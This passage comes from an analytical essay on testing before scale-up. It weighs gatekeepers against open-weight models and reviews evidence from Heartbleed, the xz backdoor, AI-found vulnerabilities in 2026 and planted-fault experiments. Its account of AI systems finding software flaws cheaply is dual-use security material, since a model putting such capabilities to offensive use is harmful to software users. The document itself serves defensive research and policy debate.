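The most common objection is that companies will use a gatekeeper to keep out rivals. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics see a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules written for safety end up protecting the largest companies. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), Asawa and Gonzalez think that the developers may be sincere but that nobody should take their policy advice at face value. Nearly everyone who understands the most advanced models works for a company that sells them, so a regulator would have to learn from the people it regulates. Even outside evaluators depend on the developers, who decide which evaluators get access, when they get it, and how much they may publish.

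Asawa and Gonzalez recommend independent public-interest institutions that could do their own advanced research and advise regulators, with lasting support from governments, industry and philanthropists. Nobody has yet built one on the scale they describe. Their proposal would weaken the capture objection only if the institutions stayed independent of the companies that fund them.

A gatekeeper can also block good projects. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can veto a project. If twenty reviewers each have a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, and one objection is enough, they will stop a harmless project 64% of the time. A majority vote would almost never make this mistake if the reviewers' errors were independent. So the danger comes from giving many people a veto, and a gatekeeper with one clear decision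 procedure can avoid it.

Critics of gatekeepers can also cite history. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by defying the authorities or their peers, including Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Society already restrains such people with punishments and lost careers, according to the essay, so a further rule in favour of conformity would mostly hold back progress. Bostrom and his co-authors had conceded that their principle might fail a test against history, but replied that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than harmful ones. Neither side has a count of all the occasions on which someone acted alone, so neither can show how often doing so turned out well.

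Acting quickly does not guarantee good judgement. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new Mythos and Fable models, including access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) describes how Anthropic cut off everyone to comply, then prepared to restore access on 1 July after the Department of Commerce lifted the controls. Asawa and Gonzalez called the order's effect on safety debatable. The order came quickly, but it left legitimate customers everywhere without access for about two weeks.

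In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander makes a political argument against acting early. He argues that voters resent the burden of preparing for a disaster but demand action after a small one, so safety advocates should use their limited influence only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks criminal hacking fails this test, because governments would respond long before the damage became unbearable. He expects the same of bioterrorism, since AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. He concedes that such attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

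Another worry is the gatekeeper's own power. Asawa and Gonzalez fear that strict limits would leave a few unelected people in control of how everyone uses AI. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) presents open models as the only thing that lets activists resist authoritarian governments. A government that licenses models could abuse that power, and a test for dangerous abilities could become a test for unwelcome opinions. Advocates of a gatekeeper can reduce this risk by limiting its authority to a short list of severe harms, but they cannot remove it.

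Finally, a national gatekeeper cannot bind other countries. Bostrom and his co-authors observe that if each country sets its own rules, the most optimistic country takes the place of the most optimistic scientist. If each of the twenty groups has a 0.95 chance of holding back, and a national rule makes twelve of them certain to do so, the chance that all twenty hold back rises from 36% to 66%. But if those twelve were already careful, at 0.99 each, and the eight beyond the rule's reach were at 0.90, the chance rises only from 38% to 43%.

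Restricting access to one model may not keep others from matching what it can do. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that after Anthropic restricted Mythos to participants in a programme called Glasswing, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code by combining older open-weight models. Their task was easier, because Mythos had already found flaws in that code. Still, if cheap models working together come close to an expensive one, a gatekeeper who assesses models one at a time will miss part of the danger. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, adds that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate.

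Supporters of national rules reply that the rules don't need to stop everyone. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that people must get large models from a hosting site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that US law can reach the American companies that provide both. Laws against other harmful goods work this way without perfect enforcement. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Such measures would deter ordinary users better than a capable attacker, who needs just one copy.

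Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China would need to take part. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and then for "security and controllability". Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance the two. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing is apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Such restrictions could serve commercial or strategic aims without involving any safety test.

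### Where the two sides part

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. The July signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can control them after release. Amodei, Casper and Özcan's group accept that open models widen access or help independent research. Neither side thinks keeping a model closed makes it safe, and both want better ways to evaluate models. They disagree about the four conditions.

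The two sides first disagree about whether enough people will test if nobody has a duty to. Defenders of diffuse testing expect users and researchers to examine whatever matters to them. Critics expect too little testing where it is expensive and the harm would fall on someone else.

Whether a gatekeeper or a varied crowd is better at finding faults depends on which kind of fault matters most. A gatekeeper can insist on thorough tests for dangers that experts have already listed. A varied crowd is more likely to find an unlisted danger, but may never run the expensive test that would reveal a known one.

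Defenders expect scientists to report faults because they are free to publish and get credit for finding them. Critics answer that people who discover a fault in their own work have reasons to keep quiet, and that a voluntary report may not reach anyone with the power to act. They therefore want a duty to report and a named body to receive the reports.

The July signatories and advocates of a gatekeeper disagree most about whether scale-up should wait for evidence of safety. The advocates would require it to wait, whereas the signatories would attach protections to harms that have already occurred. Defenders of early release have to show that people can detect and repair the harm before it becomes severe. Advocates of delay have to show that the test is sensitive enough to justify waiting, and that developers who aren't bound by the requirement won't release something equally dangerous in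 the meantime.

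## Do enough people look? The record of open-source software

We would especially expect people to look for problems in open-source software, even when no one has a duty to. Anyone can read the code for free and without permission, and companies and governments everywhere depend on it. Raymond based his confidence in many testers on this field. Since then, people have missed some serious problems and caught others very quickly, and in 2026 AI models produced a large amount of evidence about what human readers had overlooked.

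### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of code that other programs use to encrypt internet traffic. On 31 December 2011 its developers added a minor feature called Heartbeat, which lets one computer check that it can still reach another. They released it on 14 March 2012 with a mistake that let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the mistake on 21 March 2014, a little over two years after release. By then the flawed code was in wide use. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), estimated that 24 to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first, including at least 44 of the top 100.

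In a post that Zeus News reproduced, Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, went through the people who could have caught the mistake. The programmer who wrote the code had a good record and had helped to write the specification. The OpenSSL team reviewed his work and saw nothing wrong. Multinational companies and governments used the library, and academics had published papers on its weaknesses. Marquess wrote that finding this bug would have been "a feather in the cap" for any security researcher. He thought the real mystery was why such mistakes didn't happen more often.

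People did review the code, but few did so regularly and almost nobody paid them for it. According to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*, the project had one full-time worker, and Marquess wanted half a dozen. Its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue estimated that this would pay for about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. At the foundation's consulting rate of $250 an hour, it would have paid for eight hours.

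Donations were only a small part of the income. The developers also sold support and consulting, but customers usually paid for a particular feature or certificate, and few of their contracts covered code review or general upkeep. Marquess also had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody had time to work on. In the week after the news broke, about 200 people sent the foundation a total of about $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. OpenSSL may have had enough users to match the arithmetic of 200 independent testers, but very few of them were testing the software.

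News of the flaw was also slow to reach the people who could repair the code. Google fixed its own servers on the day Mehta found the flaw, and told the OpenSSL team eleven days later, on 1 April. CloudFlare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had heard on 31 March. On 2 April the security firm Codenomicon found the same flaw independently and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre, which told OpenSSL on 7 April. OpenSSL published a corrected version that day. Cisco, Juniper and the makers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, learned of the flaw at the same time as everyone else.

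Durumeric and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the announcement, but attempts began within 24 hours of it. All but five of the top 100 sites had a fix in place within a day. Among the top million, 11% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two days and 3% after almost two months. The researchers then wrote to the operators of the remaining servers in two waves, so that they could compare operators who had been warned with those who had not. The warning raised the rate of repair by 47%, so some of the delay evidently came from operators not realizing that their servers were vulnerable.

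Because of a fault, the researchers' scanner recorded a server as safe when a check timed out. By their estimate, this wrongly cleared 6.5 to 10.5% of hosts. Users of open-source software make a similar mistake when they treat unexamined code as if someone had examined it and found no fault.

### The xz back door

xz is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, looked after it, and he had said publicly that he had little time for it. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful contributions, while other accounts pressed him to share control. Tan became a co-maintainer. In the versions released on 24 February and 9 March 2024, Tan hid a back door, a secret way in, that could have given its owner access to a great many servers.

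Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, was measuring its speed when he noticed that remote logins to his test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered some odd warnings from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced both to xz, and on 29 March, 34 days after the back door was released, he published his findings on a mailing list for open-source security.

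Openness helped Freund, who could take every component apart without anyone's permission. But reading the code in the usual way would probably not have exposed the back door, because Tan had put an essential part of it only in the packaged releases, not in the public repository. Freund found it because it was slow. Tan's second version had already dealt with the warnings, and if it had also been quicker, Freund would have had no reason to investigate.

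The timing of the discovery mattered as much as luck. Debian, Fedora and other projects that assemble Linux systems try new components in test editions before moving them into the stable editions that most servers run. The bad versions of xz had reached the test editions and a few fast-moving ones, but not the stable releases of Debian or Red Hat. If they had been found a year later, the result would have been a disaster on the scale of Heartbleed or worse. Raymond had described this practice of letting cautious users stay on older versions, and here it gave testers time to find the problem before it spread widely, which OpenSSL's users never had with Heartbeat.

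The attacker picked xz, a compression tool, because it got little attention. Nobody was paid to check what its new co-maintainer was adding, and Freund's paid work at Microsoft was improving a database. The attacker patiently helped an overworked volunteer, who was glad of it, for more than two years. This approach would have been much harder to use against a project with several paid reviewers.

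### How long flaws last

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, measured typical latency in its 2020 *State of the Octoverse*. A vulnerability usually went undetected for 218 weeks, or just over four years, before disclosure. Once people knew about it, they usually released a fix in a little over four weeks. Suppose that 218 weeks is the average and that people discover flaws at a steady rate. Then they would find

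1 − e^(−5/218) ≈ 2.3%

of them in the first five weeks. Catching xz in that time was very unusual by this standard, although a back door that slows down logins is easier to notice than an ordinary mistake.

GitHub could count only the flaws that somebody eventually found. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation avoided this problem by using a private group's data on more than 200 exploits (working attacks) it had built on flaws unknown to the software's makers. They could then start with flaws the group had already found and measure how long others took to find them. The flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years after the group discovered them, and outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the collection in a year. The sample included closed software, and a group that wants lasting exploits will prefer obscure flaws, so the figures probably understate how quickly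 people find ordinary ones.

At 5.7% a year, the chance that outsiders would find a given flaw is about 11% within two years and about 0.2% within any particular 12 days. Yet Mehta and Codenomicon found Heartbleed 12 days apart, after two years in which nobody had reported it. This may have been a coincidence, but more likely something led both to examine the same code, perhaps the error that Apple had corrected in its own encryption code that February. A library that hardly anyone reads one year can have several expert readers the next.

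The overlap between searchers also gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain, with less overlap suggesting more flaws. If two people independently find 100 flaws each and 10 of them are the same, the total is probably about 100 × 100 / 10 = 1,000, so together they have found fewer than a fifth. This estimate tends to be too low, because both searchers will find the easy flaws first.

Other failures come to light much faster than GitHub's average. In September 2025 an attacker tricked the maintainer of several small but very widely used packages on npm, the main library of JavaScript components, into giving up his login, and published malicious versions. Security firms that automatically scan new packages flagged them, and they were removed the same day. This was a success for diffuse testing, since competing companies were watching a public feed and had every reason to announce a find first.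 But developers' systems often fetch the newest version of a package automatically, so scale-up begins almost at once. Later that month a self-spreading attack got into several hundred npm packages before people contained it.

### Do more reviewers mean fewer flaws?

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Raymond's law directly in 2009 on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They counted how many developers had changed each file. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer.

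People who change a file aren't necessarily checking it, so in 2014 Meneely and other colleagues studied code review in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. They examined about 159,000 reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped review fixes for security flaws.

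None of this proves that an extra reader makes code worse. Complicated and exposed parts of a program attract both more people and more flaws, and a large number of reviewers may be a response to existing problems. People may also read less carefully when they see six colleagues reading too. Either way, the number of reviewers is a poor guide to safety.

The finding about experience fits the arithmetic. Twenty reviewers who each have a 1% chance of noticing a flaw will find it 18% of the time if they work independently. One reviewer with a 20% chance does slightly better. The figures are invented, but such differences between people are plausible for security flaws, because a program with a security flaw works normally for everyone who isn't attacking it.

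### What AI models found in 2026

After Heartbleed, OpenSSL got money, and with it more developers and closer outside scrutiny. On 27 January 2026 it announced twelve flaws that its maintainers had not known about. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the security company AISLE as saying that its AI system found all twelve, and 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws given 2025 numbers in the public catalogue. The project's own list, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, credits one of the twelve jointly to two AISLE researchers and a finder from another firm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026), some of the flaws dated from 1998, the year the project started, so they had remained through both the years of neglect and the twelve years of attention after Heartbleed.

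In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at attacking software for general release, and gave it to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing. Anthropic's researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on. People had tested FFmpeg with millions of random files and written research papers about how to do it. The mistake in its code dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when somebody reorganised the code. The flaw was not critical, but every human and automated checker since then had missed it.

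The searches were cheap. About a thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful attempt cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which attempt would succeed. Several hundred attempts on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. The OpenBSD attempts cost about ten times what OpenSSL used to receive in donations each year.

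These results come close to a natural experiment. The code stayed the same while a much stronger searcher examined it, so every flaw it found was one that earlier searchers had missed. Because the software was already in wide use, each flaw was also a failure of testing before scale-up. We can't calculate what share of the flaws the earlier searchers caught, because nobody has compared the new findings with everything people had already found and fixed in the same code. But the results do show that a famous, heavily read project can still have many old flaws.

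### Checking the counts

Anthropic keeps a running total of its findings in open-source software. The May figures, which Openwall (2026) copied to its security mailing list, can be compared with the November figures in Anthropic (2026). The May figures for candidates and confirmation come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), whose confirmation rate covers only flaws that the model had rated high or critical.

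| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed, of those reviewed | 90.6% of 1,752 | 94.2% of 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Six outside security firms do most of the reviewing. Their 94.2% rate is impressive compared with an earlier search, in which 759 crashes yielded nine confirmed new flaws, according to a paper on the CyberGym benchmark summarised in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). But Anthropic pays the firms, and they review the most serious-looking candidates first. The rate also includes flaws that had already been reported or that the maintainers do not intend to fix. And 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without this review, in some cases at the maintainers' request, so they may include false alarms.

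Outsiders complained early on that they could not judge the numbers. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out that Anthropic had not published how often the model flagged sound code. The company had reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but that figure does not measure false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. In June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier found "something fishy about the data" and objected to being asked to trust the company.

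Some of his suspicion was justified. Anthropic released details of more findings at the end of August, and Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed them in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). He counted 202 repaired flaws in the detailed ledger, against 421 on the summary page. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may prefer to play down flaws in their own work, but they also know which parts of a program an attacker can reach, which the contractors may not. For curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, five reports yielded only one actual vulnerability.

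Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered several of its totals in November because many of the findings it had reported were duplicates. The company has also published a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders will be able to check later that it hasn't altered the details. This is better than asking for trust, but it can't reveal false alarms that were never entered in the ledger. Garrity still thinks such tools are extremely valuable for finding flaws.

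The largest figure for how long flaws go undiscovered comes from Z.ai, a Chinese AI company. An August 2026 copy of its *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger") lists 2,436 findings in 269 projects, 1,097 of them rated critical or high severity. Z.ai dates the oldest flaw to 1981 and puts the average time before discovery at 26.6 years, more than six times GitHub's typical figure. Part of the difference may be real, because a stronger searcher finds old flaws that never entered GitHub's data. But Z.ai had published only 53 of the findings, about 2%, so outsiders can't check the average.

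It is also unclear how much credit the company's models deserve. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports Z.ai's claim that its models found the flaws. Z.ai made the claim while announcing GLM-5.3, whose weights it was holding back for two weeks. According to noze, the ledger lists 1,364 findings (56%) submitted by the security firm Clouditera and hundreds more from laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities. This looks like the work of a community that shares tools, which is encouraging for diffuse testing but makes the list weak evidence about any single model.

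### The patching backlog

By 2 November maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 12%, up from 6% in May. Over the same period the number of reports without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,460, because Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws while maintainers patched 532.

In May, Anthropic explained the low number by saying that most maintainers were still within the 90 days it allows them before it publishes details. It expected many more patches soon. Every flaw it had reported by then passed the 90-day mark in August. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, only 39% of the flaws would be patched, and some of the patches must be for later reports. Some of the unpatched reports will be false alarms, duplicates or flaws that the maintainers consider harmless, and Anthropic says it may miss repairs that maintainers don't announce.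 The true share is therefore somewhat higher, but these cases are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

A more ordinary cause is a shortage of people to do the work. On average a serious flaw took two weeks to patch. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. They were already receiving a flood of poor reports that other people had generated with AI. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, wrote on a mailing list in April that their processes were "bursting at the seams" (Stanley 2026). Anthropic also has a backlog. By November its reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings, and it had passed 1,862 of them on to maintainers.

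Delay matters more if others are likely to find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 of Anthropic's published findings that maintainers had already repaired before the company reported them. RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year was based on human searchers using different methods, and it may be far too low now that many people can point similar models at the same code. In another April message, Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume others could easily discover any flaw that AI had helped to find, in which case there would be little point in keeping it secret during a repair. Coopersmith (2026), who works at Oracle, quoted this in a reply and added that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that look up internet addresses seem to agree.

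If they are right, keeping a flaw secret is becoming a less reliable way to gain time to fix it. Publishing it at once lets more people help with the repair but also shows attackers where to look. Secrecy protects users only while nobody else has found the flaw. Which is better for a project depends on how soon its users install updates, and Heartbleed showed that this varies widely.

The backlog shrinks where developers have paid staff to repair their own code. Mozilla, whose employees maintain the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for a single version while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also sells companies a scanning tool, and within three weeks of its launch, customers had used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is because these companies were repairing their own programs, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers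 and a slower reporting process. The comparison is rough, since companies can choose easy repairs and outsiders can't see which ones they made.

### What openness supplies

Openness gives people the right and the means to look. Freund, Codenomicon, AISLE and the laboratories on Z.ai's list all searched other people's code without a contract, in some cases across political rivalries. When a company makes large claims about its findings, as Anthropic did, outsiders can check them against the code and correct them, as curl's maintainer did. Most users can also get the fix for free. The two organisations that failed to notice Anthropic's break-ins had none of these advantages.

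Publishing source code doesn't ensure that anyone reads the dull files. Volunteers choose what interests them, researchers choose what will make a good paper, and companies choose what their customers ask for, which left OpenSSL's code to a handful of people and xz to one. The work that depends on payment includes regular review by people with security experience, checking who gains control of neglected components, and above all sorting bug reports and fixing the bugs. Automated searching has made sorting and fixing more urgent. If each of the roughly 4,460 unpatched reports took ten hours to deal with at the OpenSSL foundation's old rate of $250 an hour, clearing them would cost about $11 million. The ten hours are a guess, but even several times that sum would be small for the companies that use the software. Anthropic has started helping an existing fund, the Alpha-Omega project, support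 maintainers in handling these reports.

The easiest improvement would be to run such searches before release, before a flaw can harm users. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to do this in the long run, but think attackers may have the advantage first. Searching before release would give the people who check software a real chance of catching a large share of the flaws, provided somebody also has time to fix them.

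AI models also check software unevenly. Schneier and Lie expect them to do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers, the Linux kernel and popular open-source projects. The models are likely to do worse on software for medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks. Most of that software is closed, and few outsiders have been able to read it.

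## How many faults do careful checkers find? Experiments with planted errors

When AI models found old flaws in open-source code in 2026, nobody could work out what share people had already caught, because nobody knew how many flaws the code had contained. In a planted-fault test, researchers avoid this problem by inserting a known number of errors into a paper, a program or a batch of orders. They then give it to the people or tools that normally check it and count the errors caught. If the checkers find 12 of 40 planted faults, their catch rate for faults of that kind is 30%.

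We can't work out what share of a program's flaws a team caught just from the number it reports. A team that reports 30 flaws has caught 86% of the total if the program contained 35, but only 10% if it contained 300.

Planted faults also allow a rough estimate of the number of real ones. Suppose the checkers find 80% of the planted faults and 20 previously unknown real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 25 and five remain, but if they are only a quarter as easy to find, there were about 100 and 80 remain. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones. The catch rate may also be too high if the checkers know that faults have been planted. And the catch rate means little unless the material includes some sound items, because a checker who flags everything will catch every fault.

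### Reviewers at a medical journal

Before a scientific journal publishes a paper, it usually asks a few experts to look for mistakes. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) tested how well this works at the BMJ, the British medical journal. They took a paper that the journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. None spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later survey of the subject.

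The experimenters tested whether reviewers did better when they didn't know who had written the paper, or when they had to sign their reports. Neither made any difference. One of the five groups didn't know it was part of a study, and the results show no sign that knowing helped the others.

Ten years later, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each received the same three papers, with nine major and five minor errors in each. Some reviewers had face-to-face training, some a self-taught course and the rest no training. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training helped only slightly. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic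 publishing.

These figures may understate what the reviewers noticed, because one fatal error is enough to advise an editor to reject a paper. A man who had unknowingly reviewed one of the BMJ's doctored papers later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. But stopping early can't explain all of the shortfall. In the 2008 trial, the error that reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had not stopped because they had already found enough to reject the paper, yet fewer than 40% of them noticed this error, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection.

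The planted errors also seem to resemble real ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the real reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials, a somewhat lower share than reviewers found of the planted errors. In another experiment, described in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of reviewers didn't realise that the results of a fictitious paper didn't support its conclusions.

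Journals use more than one reviewer, so it matters whether different reviewers find different errors. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting each of the nine errors. Three reviewers working separately would find 66% of the errors between them, and ten would find 97%. Now suppose the chance is 70% for three obvious errors and 10% for six obscure ones. A single reviewer still finds 30% on average, but three find only about half and ten find 77%, because extra reviewers mostly find the obvious errors again. The BMJ results look more like this uneven case, since reviewers often noticed the biased assignment of patients and were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

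### The flawed patches sent to Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes) to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They used false names and told nobody what they were doing. Their paper on these "hypocrite commits" appeared online that November, and a leading security conference accepted it for 2021.

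The kernel developers did better than the paper implied. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, investigated in 2021 and found that three of the four test patches were flawed. Reviewers stopped all three, and their first replies came after about seven hours, four and a half hours and six days. They accepted the fourth patch, which was correct. The paper had presented it as a flaw they missed, but the patch's author had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked.

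Reviewers caught all three patches, but three is a small sample. If they caught only half of such patches, they would still catch all three one time in eight. One of the three was also unusually easy to recognise, because it copied an earlier bad patch that had inspired a conference talk.

The board then rechecked 435 older contributions, nearly all submitted in good faith by members of the same university. It judged 349 of them correct. Another 39 were wrong and still needed repair, and 25 had been wrong until other developers fixed them. So reviewers who stopped every sabotaged patch had let through about 64 honest mistakes. The catch rate of the review itself is unknown, because nobody counted the wrong patches that reviewers had turned away. After acceptance, developers had found and repaired 25 of the 64, or 39%.

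The kernel developers were angry, mostly because their time had been wasted. One maintainer had taken the trouble to teach an apparent beginner how to correct a patch that the sender already knew was bad. The researchers asked for consent only in April 2021, after the dispute had become public. By then Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel maintainer, had asked his colleagues to stop accepting contributions from the university. The researchers withdrew the paper on 26 April. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering* (2021), the university accepted the board's findings and apologised.

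The secrecy also made the test realistic, because reviewers who expect a trap behave differently. The researchers could have kept most of that realism by telling only two or three senior maintainers beforehand, so that they could stop any bad patch that got through. This would still have used volunteers' time without their agreement, but someone in the project would have been answerable for it.

### The flaws that DARPA hid

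DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that search open-source programs for flaws and repair them without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit, and the winners received $4 million. The teams knew the programs contained flaws and had a strong incentive to find them.

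In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, or 86%, and patched 43, according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, 22 flaws were found, or 37% of those planted for that round (DARPA, 2024). DARPA first gave the number of flaws planted in the final as 70, which would have made the detection rate 77%, and later corrected it to 63.

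The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18. In *SoK*, a detailed analysis of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25. If real flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, of which the systems found 86%, there would have been about 29 in total and only four would remain. There are good reasons to doubt that 24 widely used projects had so few left.

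The planted flaws were easier to find than most real ones. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that bombards software with many automatically generated inputs, on the parts of the code that contained flaws. It found 34 of the 63 within six hours. The organisers had meant some of these to be easy, because they wanted to test repair. But the contest used projects that a public service called OSS-Fuzz already fuzzes, so any real flaw still in them had probably survived a great deal of fuzzing. A fairer comparison leaves out those 34 flaws, and the systems found 22 of the remaining 29, or 76%.

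Even 76% probably overstates the systems' ability to find flaws. Fifteen of those 22 flaws lay in a recent change to the program, and the organisers had told the systems which change to examine. The flawed changes were at most 1,407 lines long, whereas one of the full programs had 4.9 million lines. The organisers also modelled most of the planted flaws on old, known ones, although they wrote new versions so that the language models could not rely on memorised answers.

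Systems missed several flaws for reasons that had little to do with skill. One planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded correct findings. The network analyser Wireshark was so large that it filled some systems' disks. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, and another produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before crashing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that used only standard techniques, but reliably, would have finished in the top three.

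The organisers also tested for false alarms by asking the systems to judge 13 reports of supposed flaws, five of them bogus. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's opinion judged ten and nine correctly, where guessing would have got six or seven. Passing automatic tests was weak evidence of a good patch. Zhang and colleagues had two AI coding agents patch the planted flaws, and two people then checked by hand every patch that passed all the automatic checks. The reviewers rejected 38% of these patches from one agent and 46% from the other.

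The contest took place eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so today's systems would probably find more than 86% of the same 63 flaws.

### The DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order are supposed to screen requests for sequences from dangerous pathogens. In 2024, with the FBI's approval, a team led by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this screening. Esvelt told a US Senate committee (*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024) that 36 of the 38 suppliers the team ordered from shipped DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Both the orders and the shipments were legal.

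The suppliers' trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, called the study misleading. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, it said that suppliers knew the orders were linked to prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. Twelve of the companies were members. Esvelt's testimony conflicts with the consortium's account of how much the suppliers knew about the buyer. If the consortium is right, the test measured how readily suppliers trust a respectable customer rather than whether they fail to recognise a dangerous sequence.

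Another test supports the view that failure to recognize dangerous sequences was not the main problem. NIST, the US standards agency, built a set of harmless and dangerous sequences from current screening recommendations and sent them, without the answers, to the developers of screening tools. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous ones, and the tools disagreed mainly over what should count as dangerous. A company can still let most test orders through while using a tool that does well on a standard list, because a person or a company policy decides whether to ship the order. Also, somebody who wants to get past a screen will not choose their order from the standard list.

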